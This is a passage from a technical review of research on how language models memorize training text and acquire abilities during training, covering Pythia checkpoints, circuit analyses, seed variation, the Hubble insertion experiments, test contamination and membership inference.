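The classifier is right about nine times out of ten at step 10,000, which is 7 percent of the way through training. At 16 percent of the way through, the 2023 method found half of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. Eichin and colleagues present their result as evidence that memorization can be predicted much earlier than the 2023 study reported, but the two studies measured different things.

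The 2023 method predicts that the finished model will memorize a sequence only if a checkpoint can already reproduce it. If the checkpoint gets 31 of the 32 tokens right, the method predicts that the finished model will not memorize the sequence. A classifier that uses the loss can detect this near miss. It also has the advantage of training on sequences whose outcomes in the finished model are known, but an engineer in the middle of a training run doesn't have those outcomes.

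The samples differ even more. Half of the 128 sequences were memorized, compared with about 1.6 percent of the full corpus in the standard 12-billion-parameter model. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of memorized sequences and 90 percent of the others. In a random sample of 100,000 sequences, 1,600 of them memorized, it would correctly flag 1,440 and wrongly flag 9,840, for a recall of 0.90 but a precision of only 0.13. The 2023 checkpoint has a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.92, so it misses more memorized sequences, but a smaller share of the sequences it flags are false alarms.

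So the results don't really contradict each other. An engineer who wants high recall might well prefer the classifier, but nobody has shown that it stays accurate on code, templates or a random sample of the corpus. Eichin and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and say that computing their measures for the whole dataset is infeasible. Researchers would have to apply both approaches to the same random sample and compare their recall at equal precision to find out which is better. Biderman, Khan and colleagues still listed predicting specific memorized sequences as an open problem in June 2026.

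### Removing memorized text from a finished model

The decomposition also ranks weights by how much they contributed to lowering the loss on the memorized sequences. Eichin and colleagues set the highest-ranked weights in the finished 1-billion-parameter model to zero, leaving out the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. Removing about one weight in 5,000 made almost all the memorized sequences impossible to extract when the rankings came from the first 2,000 steps, and one in 50,000 was enough when they came from later in training. Removing one in 50,000 raised the loss on the control text by less than 0.1.

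In the same model, disabling a single first-layer attention head, a component that passes information between positions in a text, left only 5 of the recited sequences and 1 of the recollected ones extractable. It also raised the control loss by about 0.25, so the probability of the correct token fell by roughly a fifth on average. No single head had this effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

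These experiments are better evidence of causation than the alignment values, because the researchers changed the weights and observed the result. But they ranked the weights using the same 64 sequences they then tested, so it is uncertain whether other memorized text would disappear too. The model may also still assign these texts an unusually high probability, and a different prompt might lead it to reproduce them.

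### Other model families

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) ran the 32-token extraction test on 20 models from six families with public training data: Pythia, three generations of OLMo, OpenLLaMA and the code model StarCoder. Within each family, larger models memorized more, and the rate rose roughly in a straight line on logarithmic scales. Rates differed by up to a factor of 100 between families, with StarCoder highest at nearly 10 percent and the first generation of OLMo lowest.

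The Pythia rate is therefore a poor guide to how much an unrelated model has memorized, even one of the same size. More capable models don't necessarily memorize more, either. The third generation of OLMo had lower rates than the second at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the third generation's larger training corpus. As with the Pythia twins, each family completed text from its own corpus, so the differences in rates reflect how predictable the text is as well as how much the models retain.

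Ordinary prose also made up a larger share of what larger models memorized. In Pythia, its share rose from 5.5 percent at 1 billion parameters to 8.6 percent at 12 billion, while code and similarly rigid text made up about three quarters. In OpenLLaMA, the share of prose rose from 21.9 percent at 3 billion parameters to 28.1 percent at 13 billion, and it also rose in the OLMo families. This resembles the rapid growth of recollection in Pythia, although Chen and colleagues sorted text by type, not by number of copies.

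The forecasting problem also appears outside Pythia. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) studied fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same data and tested which sequences each could reproduce. The largest model had memorized 93 to 95 percent of what the smallest had.

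The number of memorized sequences grew with model size N as N^0.39 to N^0.83, depending on the dataset, so a model 28 times larger memorized between 4 and 16 times as many sequences. The smallest model can therefore have memorized at most about a quarter of the sequences that the largest one did. Pythia showed the same combination of high precision and low recall, with different models, data and type of training.

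Borkar and colleagues got much better predictions by looking at the model before fine-tuning. For each sequence, they measured how well the original model predicted it and how much a single training step on it reduced the loss. They trained a classifier on the outcome of one fine-tuning run and used it to rank the sequences of another dataset by risk of memorization. They excluded sequences that the original model could already reproduce, so as to count only what fine-tuning had added.

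With Pythia 1.4B, the top 1 percent of the ranking contained 95 percent of the memorized sequences for general web text, but only 33 percent for code and 7 percent for chatbot conversations. Part of this difference is unavoidable because the model memorized about 4 percent of the conversations, and even a perfect ranking could fit only about a quarter of those it memorized into the top 1 percent. The classifiers also worked across the Pythia, Qwen and Llama families, with an average AUC of 0.924 when applied to a different family, compared with 0.964 within the same one.

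Repetition mattered here too. Borkar and colleagues found that memorized sequences usually shared far more of their wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than did unmemorized sequences that were equally easy for the original model to learn. *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, by Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), reaches a related conclusion about training over several epochs. Memorization seemed to depend on recognizing patterns, and models did not simply accumulate sequences or retain the most recent ones.

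The success with fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem posed in the 2023 study. A developer about to fine-tune already has a capable model and can measure how it responds to each sequence. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the developer still has to train a trial model or complete the first part of the full run.

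## How other abilities appear during training

Researchers can also use checkpoints to find when a model gains abilities that have little to do with memorization, such as multiplying two numbers or working out which of two people a sentence refers to. They usually call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, but the word can also describe an ability that appears between early and later checkpoints of a single training run.

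### Sudden changes and pass-or-fail scores

A sudden rise in a test score doesn't have to mean a sudden change in the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, explain this with a simple approximation. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

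The table applies the formula to a model whose p rises during training. The last column uses the length of the extraction test for Pythia.

| Probability of each correct token | 1-token answer | 5-token answer | 32-token continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 17% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 72% |

With a 32-token answer, nearly all the improvement in the score comes after p passes 0.9, even if p rises steadily from the start. The formula wrongly treats the tokens as independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found the predicted pattern in real models. GPT-3's ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly as the model got larger when they scored whole answers, but it improved smoothly when they counted wrong digits. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench,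 a large collection of tests, appeared under one of just two pass-or-fail scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but their argument held up less well when *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested it on checkpoints. The paper scored two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three measures stayed flat until the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level, and then improved. Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain this, because two of the three measures are continuous.

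Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation based on chance. They trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed between models of the same size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result jumped. The two groups remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

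A similar pattern appeared in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The last layers were reset to random values in each of 80 copies, which were then trained further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most copies scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. With 10 percent, the copies split into two groups, and with more than 20 percent, all of them scored about as well as guessing or better.

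These experiments compared finished models, so they don't show how sudden the change is within one run. They still give reason for caution when comparing Pythia models of different sizes, because most sizes have only one run per corpus. If a 2.8-billion-parameter model has an ability that the 1.4-billion one lacks, the ability may require the larger size, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Term frequency and accuracy

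Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to study when in training a model's accuracy on a question begins to depend on how often the relevant terms occur in its training data. Earlier studies had found such a link in finished models. Because Pythia's data order is published, the researchers could count the terms in only the data each checkpoint had trained on.

To test arithmetic, the researchers asked the deduplicated models questions such as "What is 24 times 7?", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged accuracy over all the second numbers and compared the average with how often the first number had occurred up to that point in training. To test general knowledge, they used questions from TriviaQA and counted how often all the important names in a question and its answer occurred together in a training sequence.

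They report a "phase change" after step 65,000, 45 percent of the way through training. From then on, accuracy correlated with frequency in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but the correlation was largely absent in smaller ones. The table gives their results for multiplication with four solved examples in the prompt. Each value is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth, in percentage points.

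| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Model sizes clearly differ, but it is unclear when the change happened. In the 12-billion-parameter model, more than half of the growth in the gap happened by step 65,000. The gap then kept widening at a similar or slower pace, so the change appears gradual in these figures. The growth began long before the second pass through the corpus, so repeated text can't have started it.

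The result also depends on the prompt. Without solved examples in the prompt, the gap for the 2.8-billion-parameter model never exceeded 11 points and ended at 4, while the gap for the largest model still grew from 5 to 42 points.

Accuracy counts each answer as simply right or wrong, so it may hide an earlier effect of frequency. A model that gets almost every product wrong can't do much better on frequent numbers than on rare ones. Smaller models and earlier checkpoints may already have given the correct digits a higher probability when the numbers were frequent, without getting the whole answer right. Biderman and colleagues report only accuracy for these tasks, so their results can't rule this out.

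Frequency may not cause the gap, either. Small and round numbers are probably among the most frequent in ordinary text, and they are also easier to multiply. Testing for causation would require changing how often a number occurs in the training data and retraining the model.

The study used the retrained suite, so its 2.8-billion-parameter model is probably the one that seems to have trained on the standard corpus. If so, the researchers counted terms for this model in the wrong data. The error matters little for arithmetic, because two large random samples of text should rank the numbers from 0 to 99 in much the same order. It matters more for trivia, because the standard corpus contains extra copies of some pages and so extra mentions of some names. Wrong counts would tend to weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to have created this one. But without the 2.8-billion-parameter model,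 the multiplication results show only that the change happens somewhere between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters.

### Circuits across checkpoints

Researchers look for circuits to find out what changes inside a model when a score improves. A circuit is a small set of components, mainly attention heads, that can reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits at checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

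One of the four tasks is indirect object identification. The model reads an unfinished sentence that mentions one person once and another twice, and should continue with the name mentioned once. For example, after "Anna and Paul sat down to eat, and Paul passed the salt to", the right answer is "Anna". The other three test whether the model chooses a pronoun that fits a name, a verb that agrees with its subject, and an end year for a war that is later than its start year.

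To find a circuit, Tigges and colleagues estimated how much the model's performance would change if each connection between components carried information from a different, misleading sentence. They kept the most important connections, adding more until the circuit alone reached at least 80 percent of the full model's performance. They then scored the heads in each circuit for known types of behaviour:

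- **Induction heads**, as described earlier, help the model continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text.
- **Successor heads** raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".
- **Name-mover heads** copy the correct name to the end of the sentence.
- **Copy-suppression heads** lower the probability of a word that has already occurred and that the model is about to repeat.

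Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion, whatever the model's size. The corresponding abilities appeared at the same time as the heads or just afterwards. Larger models did not learn the tasks much sooner, and the two largest sizes learned to identify indirect objects more slowly than some of the medium ones.

This agreement across sizes is less precise than it sounds. From step 1,000 onwards, Pythia's public checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so the range from 2 to 8 billion tokens contains only about four of them. One model could form its name-mover heads 1,500 steps before another, and the two might still seem to form them at nearly the same time.

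Individual heads also changed roles later in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its function near the end of training, just as another head took it over. The model's performance hardly changed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes similar compensation among this model's induction heads, where some grew stronger as others weakened.

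The models' method for solving the task was more stable than the attention heads that carried it out. Tigges and colleagues measured how much the performance of models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters on the indirect-object task depended on each step of the circuit. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70 percent at the final step, with no dramatic shifts once the circuit had formed. So a researcher who studies only the finished model may describe the method correctly and still be wrong about which heads carried it out earlier in training.

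### A temporary preference for the wrong name

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines the same task early in training, where public checkpoints were too far apart for its purposes. Pythia models prefer the wrong name for a period before they learn to choose the correct one. When the choice was limited to the two names in the sentence, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly 31.7 percent of the time at step 2,000, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Its general prediction error kept falling throughout this period.

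Dahiya and Blondin measured the preference with

LD = log p(correct name) − log p(repeated name)

At step 2,000 the average was −0.753, so the repeated name was about twice as probable as the correct one. But both names were improbable, at 2.4 and 1.2 percent on average, and with greedy decoding the model output neither for almost 99 percent of the prompts. A pass-or-fail test of whether it outputs the correct name would have given a score near zero and missed the reversal. Missing a real change is the opposite of the error that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

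To locate the low point more precisely, Dahiya and Blondin trained another 160-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps on the deduplicated corpus. According to the model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026), they saved it every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000 and every 200 steps after that. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. The new model's prediction error differed from the original's by 0.287 at step 1,000 but stayed within 0.056 of it from step 2,000 on. The new run therefore closely resembles the original, but its checkpoints can't substitute for the ones missing from the original run. Most of the recovery in accuracy came after step 3,000, where the checkpoints are 200 steps apart.

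*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used the same approach to study how induction heads form, with a 14-million-parameter model saved every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. That run also used a different data order from EleutherAI's.

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the cause of the wrong preference by changing parts of the models. They identified heads that seemed to favour the repeated name, 21 of the 144 in the official 160-million-parameter model. Replacing these heads' output with their average output on sentences without a repeated name raised LD by 0.804. It also helped in the retrained model and in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. When they changed which name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' effect shifted to the new name. This is good evidence that the heads copy names rather than just happening to favour one.

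In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the head that does the most to suppress the repeated name puts 93 percent of its attention on that name's second mention. That share was less than 1 percent at step 2,000 and 85 percent at step 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. They did the same at the two larger sizes.

| Model | Accuracy at low point | With the finished head | LD at low point | With the finished head | Share of total improvement in LD |
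|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 31.7% | 68.7% | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35% |
| 410M | 29.3% | 89.3% | −0.702 | +1.876 | 68% |
| 1B | 36.3% | 81.0% | −0.543 | +0.984 | 41% |

In each model Dahiya and Blondin traced, a single head was enough to reverse the preference, so the early models already had most of what they needed to use it. The head did not account for the full improvement, because the finished models still chose correctly at least 78 percent of the time when it was disabled. Early accuracy also fell below 50 percent in the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models and in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they traced individual heads only in the three smaller Pythia models.

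### Repeating a run with different seeds

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs to measure how much training varies by chance. With the original runs, these give ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each new run has the usual 154 checkpoints and used the standard corpus, but with different starting weights and a different data order.

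In most runs, accuracy on common benchmarks began to improve around step 1,000, while measures of grammatical and other linguistic information rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then levelled off. The curves for linguistic information were very similar across model sizes, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The smaller models lost some accuracy later in training, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to saturation, a known problem in small models.

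Runs with similar overall scores can still disagree about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ measures agreement beyond chance. Two models that spread their answers evenly over four choices would agree on 25 percent of questions by chance, so actual agreement on 62.5 percent would give a κ of 0.5. Between models trained with different seeds, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement was high at first because all the models chose the same wrong answers by default. A study of one checkpoint can therefore describe the general course of training well and still be a poor guide to which questions another run would get right.

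Two of the 50 training runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4). Their prediction error rose sharply during training, and their final accuracy was unusually low. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found the same two outliers by comparing the probabilities that the finished models assign to text.

Van der Wal and colleagues also summarized each checkpoint's weights with simple statistics and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five stages. The two outliers departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell. The method is not yet useful as an early warning, because it could not reliably predict a run's final performance before step 120,000 of 143,000.

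None of the 40 smaller runs departed from the usual pattern, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters did. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate well, and the true figure at that size could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The collection has no extra seeds for the sizes from 1 to 12 billion parameters, which include all the models with a strong link between frequency and accuracy.

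Additional runs strengthen the evidence that models temporarily prefer the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine runs with 160 million parameters from the PolyPythias collection. Three are among the 45 runs with both new starting weights and a new data order, three differ from the original only in data order, and three differ only in starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50 percent in all nine, to between 14.7 and 36.3 percent, so the dip doesn't depend on a particular document coming early in training or on unlucky starting weights.

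### The second corpus as a partial replication

A model trained on deduplicated data can serve as a partial replication of its twin's run. The two models see different data in a different order, but they share an architecture, a training recipe and much of their text. If both develop an ability at about the same step, the cause is probably not the duplicates or the order of one corpus. If only one does, the cause could be the duplicates, the data order or chance.

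Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024) seem to provide such a comparison in *The Garden of Forking Paths*. They tracked the weights of the last layer, which turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible token. The weights first spread out gradually, as if moving at random, then split into two groups on either side of zero. The split came at about step 80,000 in the 70-million-parameter model and step 105,000 in the 160-million-parameter one. Nicolini and colleagues describe the behaviour as similar on both corpora.

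However, the 2024 study used deduplicated models for these two sizes and models labelled as standard for 14 and 31 million parameters, so it never compared standard and deduplicated models of the same size. The two smaller models were also among those with the wrong label until February 2026, so all four models probably trained on the same corpus. The study therefore replicates only the split across sizes.

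It is also unclear what the split means. Nicolini and colleagues think it marks the end of useful training, partly because perplexity dropped to zero at the same time. But perplexity, as they define it, can't be lower than 1, which suggests an error in the calculation. The split may instead be related to the late loss of accuracy that van der Wal and colleagues found in small models.

The temporary preference for the wrong name is a better example of replication across corpora. It appeared in 160-million-parameter models trained on the standard corpus (seeds 1, 3 and 5) and in the model of the same size trained on the deduplicated corpus with frequently saved checkpoints.

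### Timing and causes

Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that the heads they tracked are responsible for the new abilities, because those heads contribute most to performance and appear just before it improves. The timing fits this explanation, but induction heads, name-mover heads and the first gains on benchmarks all appear within a few thousand steps of one another. In Pythia, the learning rate also peaks around step 2,000, and van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations were changing fastest at about that point.

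Van der Wal and colleagues note that the early changes may be too consistent across runs to reveal which of them depend on one another. If induction heads formed at step 1,000 in some runs and step 5,000 in others, researchers could check whether an ability also appeared later in the second group. When the changes happen at nearly the same step in every run, adding more seeds doesn't make this comparison possible.

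*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that disabling a head in the finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. The survey cites Olsson and colleagues (2022), who addressed this stronger claim by intervening on the formation of induction heads.

Dahiya and Blondin's transplant shows something that disabling a head does not, which is that what the head learned later is enough to improve the early model. It doesn't explain why the models learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated one. Suppression may be useless until the models can copy, or the training data may favour this order. Dahiya and Blondin write that to distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to change the data or intervene during training to alter how copying develops, and then measure the effect on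 suppression.

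## Experiments that insert chosen text at random

Deduplication changes the number of copies of many texts at once, and nobody chose which texts had many copies to begin with. Researchers have more control if they add text instead of removing it. They collect a pool of similar passages, randomly choose how many copies of each to add to the corpus, and leave some out.

Researchers who insert passages into the training data themselves know the exact text and its number of copies, whereas a search of the Pile for exact copies misses near-copies. They choose at random which passages to insert and which to omit. The omitted passages are a fair comparison because they come from the same pool and are on average just as easy to predict. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group will consist mainly of blank space, as happened with one group of sequences in Carlini and colleagues' work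 on T5.

One training run can include thousands of these small experiments, so the method takes much less compute than the 400 runs per dataset that Zhang and colleagues needed. However, it gives an average for a group of passages rather than a score for each passage.

### How Hubble is built

The largest release of this kind is Hubble. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions (standard and perturbed). The architecture is based on Meta's Llama 3. Both corpora come from DCLM, a filtered and deduplicated collection of web pages, and the smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the shuffled larger corpus.

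| | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 billion | 500 billion |
| Training steps | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Inserted text, share of tokens | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| Training sequences with an insertion | 1.67% | 0.34% |
| Average insertions per batch | 17 | 3.4 |

The inserted texts represent the copyright, privacy and test contamination risks. They include 1,000-character passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chat logs, and test questions with their answers. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for the smaller datasets. For every text with 256 copies, about 28 have none and 10 have one, but the texts with 256 copies still account for about half of all insertions.

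To insert a passage, the developers took a training sequence of 2,048 tokens, which usually contains several documents separated by end-of-document markers. They placed the passage between two documents, with a marker on each side, then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens while keeping the whole passage. No sequence received more than one insertion. The average insertion is about 98 tokens long, so about 95 percent of an affected sequence stays the same, and most sequences don't change at all. By comparison, the training corpora of the Pythia twins differ in size by 38 percent and were used in a different order.

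A copy count is only correct if the web text doesn't already contain the passage. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the corpus for the longer insertions and removed 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002 percent of the total. Short test questions would have matched too many documents, so the team instead dropped any question that already occurred word for word in the corpus. Each model trains on its corpus only once, so it trains on a text with 16 copies 16 times.

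The insertions did not lower the models' general performance. Wei and colleagues also released the intermediate checkpoints with their optimizer states, so other researchers can continue training from them.

### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

Both perturbed models of a given size trained on the same inserted texts with the same copy counts. In the larger corpus, these copies make up a smaller share of the text and lie further apart. The table shows this for a passage with 16 copies, along with the number of copies the larger corpus would need to match the passage's share of the smaller one.

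| | 16 copies in 100 billion tokens | 16 copies in 500 billion tokens | 80 copies in 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies per 100 billion tokens | 16 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Average tokens between exposures | 6.25 billion | 31.25 billion | 6.25 billion |
| Average steps between exposures | 3,000 | 14,900 | 2,980 |

On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the larger corpus when the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more data.

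The evidence supports the direction of this effect well, but not an exact rule. Hubble can't directly compare equal rates of repetition, because matching 16 copies in its 100-billion-token corpus would take 80 copies in its 500-billion-token corpus, and no text had 80. The closest match is 64 copies in the larger corpus, or 12.8 per 100 billion tokens. The longer run also stretches the learning-rate schedule, so the spacing between copies isn't the only difference.

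More data dilutes a text only if the new data doesn't also contain it. If a developer enlarges a corpus fivefold by collecting more pages of the same kind, a common licence may appear five times as often, so its share of the corpus would stay the same. Developers also tend to train larger models on larger corpora. In Hubble, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same number of copies, and its memorization was measurable with fewer copies.

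The shape of the model had a smaller effect. Among models with about the same number of parameters, one with 32 layers memorized slightly more than one with 16, and one with 8 layers memorized less.

### Early and late insertions

Pythia's training data was in random order, which left it unclear whether placing sensitive text early in training would keep a model from reproducing that text. Hubble tests this with six more 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Each model received all its insertions during one half or one quarter of training.

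According to the standard tests, the final model had not memorized the insertions when they came only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model when they came only in the last quarter. Wei and colleagues also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps on Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences that had been inserted 256 times. In the four models with insertions in a single quarter, memorization rose during that quarter, peaked at its end and then declined.

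This is much stronger evidence for early placement than the Pythia results, because the researchers chose when the text appeared. But putting all the copies in one quarter also brings them closer together. A text with 256 copies recurs about every 47 steps in these runs, instead of about every 190. The four quarters can be compared fairly with each other because the spacing is the same in each, but the extra memorization relative to the ordinary perturbed model could come partly from the closer spacing.

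The learning rate also falls during training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of later training. Larger models may forget more slowly, as they did in Pythia. A model that can no longer reproduce a text may still keep some trace of it.

### How the prompt changes what a model reveals

The amount of memorization measured in Hubble depends on the test, even for the same text and model. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, the likelihood was significantly higher for Wikipedia passages with four copies. A test that required the model to continue the passage word for word showed no effect until there were 16 copies.

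The invented biographies show how much the prompt matters. Each one follows a template and gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a random identification code. When the prompt contained the rest of the biography, the same 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail almost every time after 16 exposures. It was much less successful when given only the person's name. It could reproduce the identification code after the full preceding text but not after the name alone, so a privacy test that used only names would have missed that the model had memorized the code.

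Wei and colleagues also tested indirect leaks with chat logs. Each log came from a person playing a character whose description was not in the corpus. Given the description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username for 34 percent of the chats with 64 copies, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When given the username and asked to pick the description, it did little better than chance.

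In another pair of models, Wei and colleagues replaced the copies of each biography with different paraphrases containing the same facts. The 8-billion-parameter model still learned the facts, picking the right answer 89 percent of the time when the prompt contained everything except one detail, compared with 100 percent for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better for biographies that appeared many times. Varied wording seems to make recall of a fact less dependent on one particular context.

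This limits how well deduplication can protect privacy, because a filter that removes repeated wording would leave such paraphrases in the corpus, and a model could still learn the personal details from them.

### Contaminated test questions

In models trained on the smaller corpus, seeing inserted test questions just once raised accuracy on those questions for three tests: PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). Accuracy on questions from the same tests that had not been inserted mostly stayed the same, so the models had memorized answers without getting better at the tasks.

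Memorization can even hurt performance, as an experiment with WinoGrande shows. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which noun a sentence refers to, using pairs of questions in which a small change reverses the answer. For example, in "The sofa didn't fit through the door because it was too wide," the word "it" refers to the sofa, but changing "wide" to "narrow" makes it refer to the door. For some pairs, Wei and colleagues inserted one of the two questions into the training data. The perturbed models then did worse on the other question than on pairs they had never trained on, presumably because the memorized answer was now wrong.

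Changing the format had a similar effect. The more copies of WinoGrande questions the perturbed model saw in multiple-choice form during training, the less accurate it became on the same questions in fill-in form. Training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not help the models answer the original questions, and they scored no better on these than guessing.

The MMLU result seems to conflict with Shilov and colleagues' finding that near-copies reinforce one another. But their study kept most of the original tokens in place and measured detection, which is more sensitive than accuracy. Together, the results suggest that a model can retain a trace of altered text without being able to answer a question from it.

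### Effects on texts that nobody inserted

Putting thousands of texts into one training run saves computation, but one insertion could affect how well the model memorizes another. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one type of insertion (copyright, privacy or test). Each behaved like the full perturbed model on its own type of text, so the three types appear to interfere minimally with one another.

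The check doesn't cover interference within a type, and Wei and colleagues found two cases of it. The perturbed models assigned higher likelihood than the standard models even to biographies that had not been inserted, because they had learned the template and which details tend to go together. In ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, many questions share their opening sentence, and the random draw put some of these questions in different groups. The perturbed models correctly answered more than half of the questions that had not been inserted, while the standard models answered almost none correctly. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was unsuitable for studying dilution. Assigning all questions with the same opening sentence to one group would have avoided the problem.

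The biographies show why both the standard twin and the omitted texts are useful. The values below are invented.

| Average log-likelihood per token | Standard model | Perturbed model |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies with 16 copies | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Biographies with no copies | −2.0 | −1.6 |

The two models differ by 1.5 on the inserted biographies. Within the perturbed model, inserted and omitted biographies differ by only 1.1. The remaining 0.4 comes from what the model learned from other people's biographies. The 1.1 difference is relevant to someone deciding whether to remove one person's record, and the 1.5 difference to a developer deciding whether to train on the whole database.

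### Detecting whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference looked easier than it is because of how researchers built their tests. A well-known benchmark, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members, so the two groups differ in date as well as membership. A method could sort them by looking for recent years and names, without using the model.

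The Pile doesn't have this date problem, because its developers split it into training and test text at random. Wei and colleagues cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) among the studies that exposed the problem. Wei and colleagues also say that most methods do only slightly better than chance on Pythia's randomly split data. But most Pile texts have few copies, and the number of copies is uncertain, so a weak result there doesn't show how many times a model must see a text before a method can detect it.

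Hubble makes this measurable. The table gives the AUC of the simplest method, which classifies a text as a member if the model predicts it well. The results are for perturbed models trained on 500 billion tokens, and the non-members are omitted texts from the same pool.

| Model and text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, little-read books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
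| 8B, biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8B, MMLU questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1B, little-read books | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| 1B, biographies | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 1B, MMLU questions | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.575 | 0.748 | 1.000 |

With one copy, the method is close to guessing for both model sizes. With 64 copies, it is almost perfect, but only for the larger model. MinK%++, a more complex method that uses only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, does better at intermediate numbers of copies. It reaches 0.943 with the larger model for MMLU questions with 16 copies.

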